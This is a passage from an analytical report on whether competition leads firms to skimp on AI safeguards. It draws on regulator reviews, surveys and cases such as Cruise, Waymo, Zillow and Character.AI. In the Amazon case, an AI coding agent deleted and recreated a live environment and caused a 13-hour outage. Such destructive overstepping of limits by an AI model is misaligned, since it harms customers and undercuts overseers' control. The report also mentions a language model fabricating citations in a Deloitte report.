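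Fourteen firms expected to use more AI, and 13 of those had started or planned improvements to their governance. Only one appeared to have finished improving its governance before the expected increase. In a few cases, speed had already affected safeguards. One firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" after a supplier recalibrated its credit-risk scores. Another kept using a credit model that its own staff had called a black box, and worried about falling behind competitors.

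ASIC's findings on harm to people outside the firm are the most useful for judging underinvestment, and they are largely what one would expect from firms that considered only their own interests. Some firms assessed risk to the business and neglected risk to consumers. For example, firms that used models built overseas to check customers' identity had planned for missed fraud but had not considered that the models might wrongly reject some groups of Australian customers more often than others. Many firms monitored their systems against business measures. One responded to unexpected results by adjusting the model until it fell within the firm's risk appetite, without checking the effect on customers. Only 12 of the 23 firms had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness, and none had specific arrangements for customers to contest AI decisions.

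APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, studied a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. All of them were adopting AI, and some were moving from internal tools to customer-facing systems. APRA found that few had put AI governance into practice. Firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents, and their security testing had gaps. Many relied on policies or after-the-fact checks to address staff misuse of AI tools, rather than technical restrictions that could have prevented it. Internal auditors often lacked the skills to examine AI, and boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations.

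APRA doesn't say how many companies had each weakness. Its letter was meant to list common weaknesses, so it covers less of what the companies did well. Still, these were some of the largest and most closely supervised firms in the country, and smaller ones are unlikely to be far ahead of them.

Both Australian reviews found weak monitoring after launch. If competition mainly leads firms to cut safeguards that delay a launch, as the models predict, it may not be the main reason for the weak monitoring. APRA suggests another reason, that companies treat AI as ordinary technology and check it at fixed points, though AI models can change or degrade between checks. Neither supervisor compared firms under strong and weak competitive pressure, so the reviews can't show whether competition is the main reason.

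European reviews have been less critical or less independent. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) found that most banks in one sample used tools that help explain how their models behave, and that riskier uses received more human checks, but it states that it presents the banks' own accounts and is not a supervisory assessment. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's September 2026 review of advanced AI and cyber security also summarises what firms told it, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). An ECB speech was more critical, pointing to material gaps in data quality, explainability, accountability and the oversight of models over their lifetime, according to the consultancy iason.

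### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 allows outsiders to check one safeguard directly. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

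Under 5 percent of the employers had an audit online, but this doesn't measure compliance, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit online may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

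Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have a strong reason to keep them private. Fines for not publishing start at $500, while a published audit that shows bias could help a rejected candidate sue, so these employers may be better off not publishing.

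Weak enforcement makes it safer for firms to stay silent. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors could not be certain about these cases because they faced the same difficulty as the students. Still, the gap suggests that the number of recorded violations can be low because officials don't look hard for them.

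### Missing access controls and data breaches

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those said they lacked proper AI access controls.

The 97 percent figure doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches. It covers only the roughly 78 organisations that had an AI breach, so interpreting it requires knowing how many of the other 522 also lacked access controls. If 80 percent of them did, about 15 percent of the organisations without controls had a breach, compared with 2 percent of those with controls, and the controls would look very effective. If 97 percent of them did, the risk would be about 13 percent either way, and the figure would be no evidence that the controls work. An organisation that has just had a breach is also likely to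 conclude that its controls weren't proper. The security case for access controls is good, but it rests more on how attacks work than on this figure.

### What companies tell investors

US public companies must describe their material risks in annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common risk, at 38 percent, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent.

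Executives have more reason to be careful in a filing than in an anonymous survey, because a misleading filing can bring a lawsuit. But they also have reason to list every risk they can think of, since a company that warned investors is easier to defend. Lawyers also read other companies' filings and copy useful warnings. The increase could therefore reflect more AI use, more worry or more copying. In each case, a company can warn that AI may cause harm without buying a safeguard or promising to prevent the harm.

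Competitive pressure could lead companies to exaggerate their AI investment or to keep quiet about it. A company may exaggerate because it fears looking outdated. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. A company may keep quiet because it is ahead and doesn't want rivals to follow, or because it worries about regulators or nervous customers. Such silence could help explain why firms in the EU experiment underestimated their rivals, though the executives may simply not have been paying attention.

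Hiring records are harder to distort than what companies say about themselves. Tania Babina and colleagues have used employees' résumés and job advertisements to measure companies' AI investment. Researchers could use the same method to count staff hired to test, monitor or audit AI. It would miss spending on software and outside services but come closer to measuring spending on safeguards than any of the surveys do.

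### Whether better governance raises earnings

Several sponsors report that companies with better AI governance do better financially. In EY's second 2025 survey, companies with real-time monitoring were 34 percent more likely to report improved revenue growth. IBM found 18 percent higher operating margins at companies that build governance and financial control into their AI systems. If better governance caused these gains, companies without it would be less profitable than they could be, and their boards would have a reason to pay for it even if they had no concern for outsiders.

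The correlation could easily arise even if monitoring did nothing to increase revenue. Suppose half of all companies are well managed, and of these, 75 percent monitor their AI in real time and 70 percent see revenue growth from it. Among the rest, 25 percent monitor and 38 percent see growth. If monitoring makes no difference within either group, 62 percent of the companies that monitor will report growth, compared with 46 percent of those that don't. Companies that monitor are then about 35 percent more likely to report growth, almost exactly EY's result, and the overall share reporting growth is 54 percent, the same as in the survey.

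Causation could also run from earnings to governance, because a company that makes money from AI can afford to monitor it. The same executive usually answers both questions, so a person who is proud of the company's AI work may rate everything highly. In IBM's figures, the companies with higher margins also deployed 16 times as many agents and spent a quarter as much of their budgets on AI. Governance alone is unlikely to explain these differences, so the two groups are probably different kinds of companies. Grant Thornton's comparison isn't evidence about governance, because it concerns how widely companies use AI. In that comparison, 58 percent of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15 percent of those still running pilots.

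Good safeguards may be profitable if they let a company safely hand more work to AI agents. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 54 percent of organisations with full controls over their agents were willing to let them handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of other organisations. Those with full controls were also more likely to name savings in time or cost as a leading benefit (64 percent against 39 percent).

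If a company uses better controls to take on riskier tasks, such as letting agents make payments unsupervised, its customers may end up no safer. Among organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 23 percent of those with full controls had failed to stop at least one such action from taking effect, compared with 38 percent of the others. The true gap may be larger, because organisations with poor monitoring will have missed some of their failures. Whether the lower failure rate outweighs the extra risk depends on how much harm an unsupervised payment can do.

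A company could test the claim by introducing real-time monitoring in randomly chosen departments and comparing results with the other departments a year later. Without such evidence, the financial case for governance rests on specific savings, such as those from finding a fault before launch, rather than on the surveys' correlations.

### Which benchmark each finding concerns

| Finding | Benchmark | Direction of the evidence |
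|---|---|---|
| Organisations that bypassed their own governance process | Declared standard | Fairly strong evidence of shortfalls, frequency unknown |
| Low confidence of passing an outside audit | Declared standard, if the audit tests the firm's own policies | Suggests shortfalls |
| Few published audits under New York's law | A legal standard | Ambiguous, because employers decide whether the law applies |
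| Firms that checked business risk and neglected consumers | Social optimum | Evidence of the expected cause of underinvestment, without a measure of its size |
| Average losses of $4.4 million | Private optimum | Ambiguous without the cost of prevention |
| Executives who chose the wrong controls | Private optimum | Suggests that firms spend badly, whether or not they spend too little |
| Reviews that slow projects | Private optimum | Shows that safeguards have a cost, which slow procedures may inflate |
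| Higher earnings at firms with better governance | Private optimum | Weak evidence of underinvestment |

Bypassed reviews are the clearest shortfalls, but a company could eliminate them on paper by promising fewer reviews. ASIC's findings on consumers deserve more weight in a forecast than bypassed reviews do, because they come from documents and match what the models predict about harm to people outside the company. The evidence is mixed on whether companies spend the amount that would best serve their own interests, and some may be spending too much on slow reviews while spending too little on access limits and monitoring.

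## Case reports of AI deployment under pressure

Surveys and supervisors' reviews rarely show how a company decided to launch or stop a particular AI system. The best records come from companies that got into trouble, because investigators and courts then read their internal messages. Each case raises the same five questions: what pressure executives faced, what they knew about the risk, which safeguard was missing or overruled, who bore the consequences of the failure, and what changed afterwards.

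The best-documented case is Cruise, a driverless taxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about 80 percent. Its main rival, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two companies competed for the same customers in San Francisco, so comparing them is closer to a controlled test than any single case.

### Pressure at Cruise

Cruise was valued at about $30 billion in 2021, more than half of GM's own market value, and GM projected that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. These figures appear in FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by GM investors. For *In a single night*, Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former Cruise employees and contract workers. One described an internal goal of reaching $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023 and said the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, made deployment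 decisions "on the fly at night". Another recalled constantly feeling that GM was watching and that Waymo was better.

Cruise began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo did. Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise* quotes New York Times reporting that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber dominated Lyft. Craig Glidden, a GM executive who helped run Cruise after Vogt left, said in an article carried by The Star (2024) that Cruise had been moving fast while its competitors had not. If Glidden is right, ambition mattered at least as much as fear of falling behind, and Cruise itself was setting the pace of the competition it felt pressure to win.

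Employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews that they were not and that staff had said so. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles, and had shrunk or stopped the fleet over small problems. People who speak to a reporter after a company collapses may remember their doubts as stronger than they were, so documents from the time are better evidence. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* relays The Intercept's report on an internal safety assessment, which warned that the cars might not take extra care around children. The assessment shows that Cruise was expanding with a serious weakness on record, but it doesn't prove recklessness, because a company with a good safety process would also write down its cars' weaknesses.

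### The crash and the decision to keep driving

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's response, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. Exponent reconstructed the crash as follows:

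1. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car.
2. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her, at about 19 miles per hour, and then stopped.
3. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over.
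4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this. It drove forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman underneath.

Exponent concluded that a careful human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Cruise's cars lacked a safeguard that would keep them stopped after hitting a person until someone knew where that person was. This safeguard would have added to the number of stalled Cruise cars blocking traffic, which San Francisco officials were already complaining about.

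The next day, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they developed a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

The record was too short to support that judgement. This was the first pedestrian injury in just over five million miles, which by the usual statistical method is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in nearly 200 million. Vogt could also learn little from the mileage about what the cars would do the next time someone ended up underneath one. The accident was rare, but it had revealed a software fault that would remain until the engineers repaired it.

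A pause to repair the software might have lasted about a month, since Cruise issued a recall in November. Even if Cruise had been earning its target revenue of $150 million a year, it would have lost roughly $12.5 million. Mathews reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. If compensation were the only cost of a second accident, the pause would hardly have been worthwhile for Cruise financially, even if it made pedestrians safer. But if a second accident would also have cost Cruise $1 billion in lost permits and trust, the pause would have paid for itself even if the chance of that accident was only 1.25 percent. The decision therefore depended on how much Vogt thought Cruise had to lose besides compensation.

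Cruise then lost its permit without a second accident, partly because it had failed to tell regulators about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company's first meetings with officials on October 3, but nobody mentioned it there. Cruise staff played a video and waited for questions, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Senior executives mainly wanted to correct news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after colleagues had learned otherwise. By that evening, executives had decided to disband the crisis team.

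Quinn Emanuel found that no single person or team at Cruise had taken responsibility for telling regulators everything. Naming someone would have cost little, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the failure. One executive wrote that night that Cruise was "under siege", and a company that feels under attack may respond to its critics first.

Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but did not interview the regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. But the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that, in a 2024 deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving the federal road safety regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.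 A company may admit more in a settlement than prosecutors could prove at trial. Even so, the Quinn Emanuel report is more reliable about what happened than about Cruise's intent.

### What the failure cost Cruise and GM

Cruise paid small fines: $500,000 under the criminal agreement, $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to the road safety regulator, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The total of about $2.1 million was 0.06 percent of the $3.48 billion Cruise lost in 2023, though Cruise would have lost much of that money without the crash. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and the company soon stopped driving everywhere. It laid off about 900 people, Vogt resigned, and GM cut the next year's budget by $1 billion. In the spending model's terms, the loss that should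 have persuaded Cruise to buy safeguards came almost entirely from regulators stopping the business and the public losing trust in it.

Cruise then became much more careful. It hired a chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, who could veto any step towards returning its cars to the road, and it resumed driving in one city with people at the wheel. By then, caution put Cruise at a competitive disadvantage. A consultant quoted by The Star thought it would need three to five years at best to catch up with Waymo's technology.

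GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion since 2016, and that it cited the time and money needed to expand, as well as an increasingly competitive market. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* puts the expected saving at more than $1 billion a year.

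### Waymo's slower expansion and its trouble on freeways

Waymo drove 20 million miles with people at the wheel before it deployed driverless cars, according to Mathews. By May 2024 its driverless taxis had operated in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since late 2022 without a serious incident.

Waymo's most persistent problem came later, when its cars were driving into construction zones on freeways. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of this. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes the software recall that followed in June. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, and the problem returned. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, when the company updated its software again.

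Three more cars entered a closed freeway, but reports disagree about when. Wilkins places this a few days after the update, which would mean the update failed. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5, the day before the update. On November 6, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states, although the order didn't require it. On November 19, it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488. According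 to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

Waymo's executives therefore knew about the fault for months. They lacked a reliable way to detect closed lanes and could have kept the cars off freeways until they had that safeguard. Returning to freeways now looks like a mistake, though it might have looked reasonable at the time if the repaired software had passed good tests. Waymo's internal discussions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software passed such tests or how much pressure executives felt to resume.

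The company points out that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over all driving, so it can be accurate even if the cars are dangerous near road works. It is a good reason to keep the taxis on city streets, but not to let them back onto freeways.

Pausing was also cheaper for Waymo than for Cruise. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) and could keep carrying passengers on other roads. The Cruise fault could have appeared on any street where a car hit someone, so only a full pause would have removed the risk. A company has less reason to delay stopping one risky use of an AI system if it can keep earning from the rest.

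### How well the two companies match

Speed wasn't the only difference between Cruise, which hurried and collapsed, and Waymo, which took its time and survived. Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* notes that Alphabet has much more money than GM. A reader commenting on the same article called Cruise's technology clearly worse than Waymo's, though basically workable. A richer company can afford to wait, and a company with better cars will have fewer accidents however quickly it deploys them. Chance also played a part, since the Cruise crash began with a human driver who hit a pedestrian and fled.

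Cruise and Waymo offer some evidence on whether one firm's accident hurts the others. Cruise's rivals feared that its troubles would bring tougher rules for everyone, which would give them a reason to care about its safety. But Waymo kept its permits, expanded to Los Angeles and soon had one fewer competitor. Its experience is closer to the models in which customers move to the safer firm than to those in which one disaster harms every firm.

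### Failures that the company mostly paid for itself

Zillow, a US property website, began buying and reselling homes in 2018 and used an algorithm to help set its offers. Its main rival, Opendoor, was growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it expected to recover. It closed the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company anticipated. He was in effect admitting that Zillow had been too confident in the precision of its forecasts. Limiting purchases until the forecasts had proved accurate would have been a safeguard against this. Investors alleged in a lawsuit that managers had also raised offers above the algorithm's figures to catch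 up with Opendoor. If so, the managers made the algorithm's errors worse. Shareholders and employees bore most of the harm, while sellers who were overpaid for their homes gained.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to look efficient. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that service quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. This partial return to human agents is better evidence that Klarna had cut one safeguard, access to a person, too far than that the assistant had failed.

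Deloitte Australia delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to a government department in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic work and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, but maintained that the findings were unaffected. Someone checking each reference would have caught the errors, probably within days. Ordinary carelessness is enough to explain them, and no public evidence shows that senior executives knew about them or that a rival's speed contributed.

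The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let an AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system two months earlier. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which interrupted one service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The company disputed that AI was to blame, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any tool could have caused the same problem. Even by Amazon's account, the missing safeguard was a limit on access. Amazon later required a second person to review such changes.

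### Harm to users at Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. One of its founders, Noam Shazeer, had left Google and complained that large companies saw too much brand risk to launch anything fun. A start-up had no such brand to protect, so it risked less by launching the same product. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, and other families followed. Character.AI then introduced a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents, but it barred under-18s from open-ended chats only in November 2025.

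The main harm fell on children and their families. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the suits, so no trial in those cases examined what executives knew about the danger and when. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, so later claimants may recover little, as in the judgment-proof problem.

### A firm that held back

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on people's personal information and act inside their apps. It advertised the feature with new iPhones, then postponed it in March 2025. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, later said that the company had a working version but that it was not reliable enough. Poor reliability could also harm users, because an assistant that misreads a request could send a private message to the wrong person.

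The delay led customers to sue over the advertisements and shareholders to sue over the company's statements, and Apple gave Siri to a different executive. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would build on Google's Gemini models, which Bloomberg had reported would cost about $1 billion a year. Yet iPhone revenue reached a record in the last quarter of 2025. Apple might have sold even more phones with the new Siri, but few customers seem to have left because of the delay. Much of the harm came from promising the feature too early. If Apple had said nothing about it in 2024, it could have tested it for another year without being sued over advertisements.

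### The cases compared

| Case | Pressure | What executives knew | Safeguard missing or overruled | Cost, and who bore it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Revenue goals, GM's hopes, rivalry with Waymo | Recorded weaknesses; the dragging, by the next morning | Staying still after hitting a person; grounding the fleet; one person in charge | Severe injury to a pedestrian; GM's investment; about 900 jobs | New leaders and a safety veto, then closure |
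| Waymo | Not public | Cars had entered closed lanes since at least May 2026 | Reliable detection of closed lanes before returning to freeways | Lost freeway rides; risk to road workers | Nationwide freeway pause, two recalls |
| Zillow | Opendoor's growth | Disputed in court | A limit on purchases while forecasts were unproven | $304 million write-down; a quarter of staff | Closed the business |
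| Klarna | Cost cutting before a share sale | Not public | Enough human agents | Worse service for customers | Rehired some people |
| Deloitte Australia | No clear evidence | Probably nothing | Checking references | Part of the fee; embarrassment for the client | Corrected report and partial refund |
| Amazon | A target for AI use | Not public | Access limits and a second reviewer | 13-hour outage for some customers | Mandatory review |
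| Character.AI | A start-up's need to grow | Untested at trial | Protection for minors | Deaths of young users; later the company itself | Limits on minors, then bankruptcy |
| Apple | Rivals' assistants | Siri was unreliable | None; Apple waited | Lawsuits and lost time | Adopted Google's models |

Competition features in several of these cases, but so does pressure to cut costs, please a parent company or meet an internal target. The missing safeguards were often cheap, such as someone to check the references at Deloitte and tighter permissions at Amazon. These failures are better evidence for EY's finding that many executives cannot match controls to risks than for a general shortage of money.

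### Escalation and optimism, at the time and in hindsight

Cruise left the clearest record of optimism before the failure. The investors' lawsuit quotes Vogt telling an audience in March 2022 that, technically, there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". His predecessor, Dan Ammann, had said in 2021 that Cruise had solved the engineering challenge of a generation. Executives talking to investors have reasons to sound more confident than they are, so these remarks don't prove what either man believed. The court dismissed the claim that Cruise had lied when it called its cars safer than human drivers, because the investors offered no figures on human drivers for comparison. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that the judge later released GM and its top executives from the suit.

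Vogt and West's refusal to ground the fleet is the closest match to the escalation experiments, because they had led the expansion, received clear bad news, and continued. But they made that decision within a day of the crash, and nobody knows what a newcomer with the same facts would have done. Kenner and Glidden were far more cautious when they took over, but by then they knew the outcome.

GM's support for Cruise after the crash is a weaker example than it first appears, because a company that wanted to keep a valuable option open would have acted in much the same way. Mathews (2024) reports that GM executives said repeatedly for more than a year that they remained committed. GM had already spent more than $8 billion, and some observers were surprised that it didn't close Cruise at once. But GM also replaced the people in charge, cut the budget, explored outside funding and eventually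 ended its support.

Zillow's months of rapid home buying look reckless only because prices then moved against the company, and it stopped soon after the losses became clear. Klarna's 2024 announcement was optimistic, but the company changed course within about 15 months. Character.AI's year of partial measures could reflect either escalation or an honest belief that they would be enough.

Hindsight also changes which warnings seem important. In January 2023, according to Fortune (2023), San Francisco's transport officials sent letters protesting about both Cruise and Waymo and asking the state to slow them down. A reader of those letters could not easily have predicted which company would collapse nine months later. Simple summaries make the problem worse. Stanford CIS (2024) objects to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" as shorthand for the Cruise crash. The phrase leaves out the human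 driver, so it is as incomplete as Cruise's own first statement, which left out the dragging.

### Why failures dominate the record

All but one of these companies are included because something went wrong. The exception, Apple, is included only because it had advertised the product it delayed. A company seldom attracts an investigation if it rushes out an AI agent and has no trouble, or if it finds a serious fault in testing and quietly drops the project. The public record therefore misses many safe launches and careful decisions.

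Researchers cannot judge the effect of competitive pressure by counting failures. If 85 percent of large technology companies put speed to market first, as EY's survey suggests, those companies would account for about 85 percent of the group's AI failures even if speed had no effect on safety. A reader of case reports would conclude that speed was to blame. To learn whether speed matters, researchers need to compare how often these companies fail with how often the other 15 percent do.

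Selection also affects what evidence is available about each case. Cruise's private messages are public because it failed so badly that its owner ordered an investigation. Waymo's messages from the same week might also contain anxious remarks about rivals and doubts from engineers, but they have not been published, so Waymo may look calmer than it was.

Driverless cars are a partial exception, because federal rules require their operators to report crashes whether or not anyone investigates. Researchers can use those reports to compare crashes per mile at companies that expanded quickly and companies that expanded slowly. For customer service agents, home-buying algorithms and AI-written reports, they would have to choose a group of launches in advance, record the pressure and safeguards at each one, and track them all, including those where nothing went wrong.

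## Competition and safety spending in other industries

In older industries, researchers can compare companies under strong and weak pressure because records of injuries, data breaches and inspections also cover firms where nothing went wrong. In most of the industries studied, competition or investor pressure was associated with lower safety, but software companies with more rivals fixed security flaws faster.

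### Emissions tests that customers want to pass

New York State licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, and nearly every driver wants to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this is equivalent to about one in every hundred failing cars passing instead.

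Garages in busy areas might simply see cleaner cars, so the researchers adjusted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also looked at cases where competition should matter less:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make them more lenient.
- The rules made the test easier to fake for cars built before 2001. An extra rival raised the pass rate for those cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
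- Owners of luxury cars rarely switch garages. Competition had no clear effect on their results.

Cleaner cars or better mechanics would not easily explain all three patterns. The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, but the evidence that competition caused it is strong.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that one more rival had little effect in New York, about one car in a hundred, because the inspection market there was already so competitive. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. The researchers used 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to track vehicles and inspection companies before and after a new rival arrived. Existing companies' pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage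 points. On the emissions check alone, the rate rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so companies rejected about half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where a monopolist gained its first rival. If AI deployers behave similarly, a study that compared industries with ten and twelve competitors could miss most of the effect of competition.

Air pollution rose by about 20 percent in the Chilean markets that gained a rival. Companies had also become more lenient about safety faults, but the researchers found no increase in accidents. Drivers may notice failing brakes and have good reason to repair them whatever the certificate says, but they don't have the same reason to fix exhaust that harms other people. Accidents have many causes, so the researchers could have missed a small increase. The pollution result is also uncertain because the government tended to add companies where the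 number of vehicles was growing. That growth would raise pollution anyway, though probably not suddenly when the rival arrived.

Stricter emissions limits may not help if inspectors can get around them. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The New York rule for newer cars worked better because it left garages fewer ways to fake a result. Carmakers have cheated as well. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked stronger competition to more cheating on emissions.

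### Safety that customers and investors rarely see

Patients would generally prefer a hospital that protects their records, but they can't easily tell which ones do. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, studied about 200 data breaches across some 380 US urban areas from 2006 to 2011 and found fewer breaches where the hospital market was more concentrated. They measured concentration by summing the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal-sized hospitals. Each additional 100 points was associated with 5 percent fewer breaches, so by their estimate an area with four equal-sized hospitals would have about 25 percent fewer breaches than an area with five.

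Much of that gap could arise because the researchers counted breaches per area and adjusted for the number of hospital beds, but not for the number of hospitals. An area with four hospitals has 20 percent fewer organisations that can suffer a breach than an area with five. If every hospital faced the same risk, the area with five would have more breaches, and competition would look harmful even if it had no effect. Larger hospitals had more breaches, which would offset part of this. When the researchers compared individual hospitals, which avoids the problem, most of the results were not statistically significant. They also compared different places rather than the same place before and after a change in competition, so the study is weak evidence that competition reduces data protection.

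Their explanation, that competing hospitals spend more on what patients notice and less on what they don't, is still plausible. They found that hospitals in competitive areas were more likely to have links to medical schools. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) suggests that hospitals respond to a breach partly by working on their image. It reports that hospitals' yearly advertising spending was 64 percent higher after a breach, other things being equal.

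Investors can also reward a company without seeing how it treats safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at US companies with how close their profits came to analysts' forecasts. Their data covered 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), and injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher when a firm met its forecast or only just beat it. According to OHS Insider, one worker in 24 was injured in those cases, compared with about one in 27 otherwise, a difference of roughly one injury for every 200 workers.

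Injuries were higher at firms that met or narrowly beat their forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Bad management and overwork during a boom are less likely explanations for this pattern, because badly run companies would tend to miss their forecasts and booming companies would tend to beat them easily. Injuries also rose with employees' workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. But companies don't end up near their forecasts at random, and one that had cut safety spending for another reason might have met its forecast because of the cut. The pressure also came from investors, not rivals, so the study is more relevant to pressure from boards that demand measurable results from AI than to the fear of falling behind competitors.

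Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This suggests that the effect of outside attention depends on whether people ask about safety or only about profit. The study doesn't prove that analysts prevent injuries, because better-run companies may attract more analysts.

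### Rushed science

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first. Teams usually work in secret, so they can't tell how close a rival is. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition leads to worse work.

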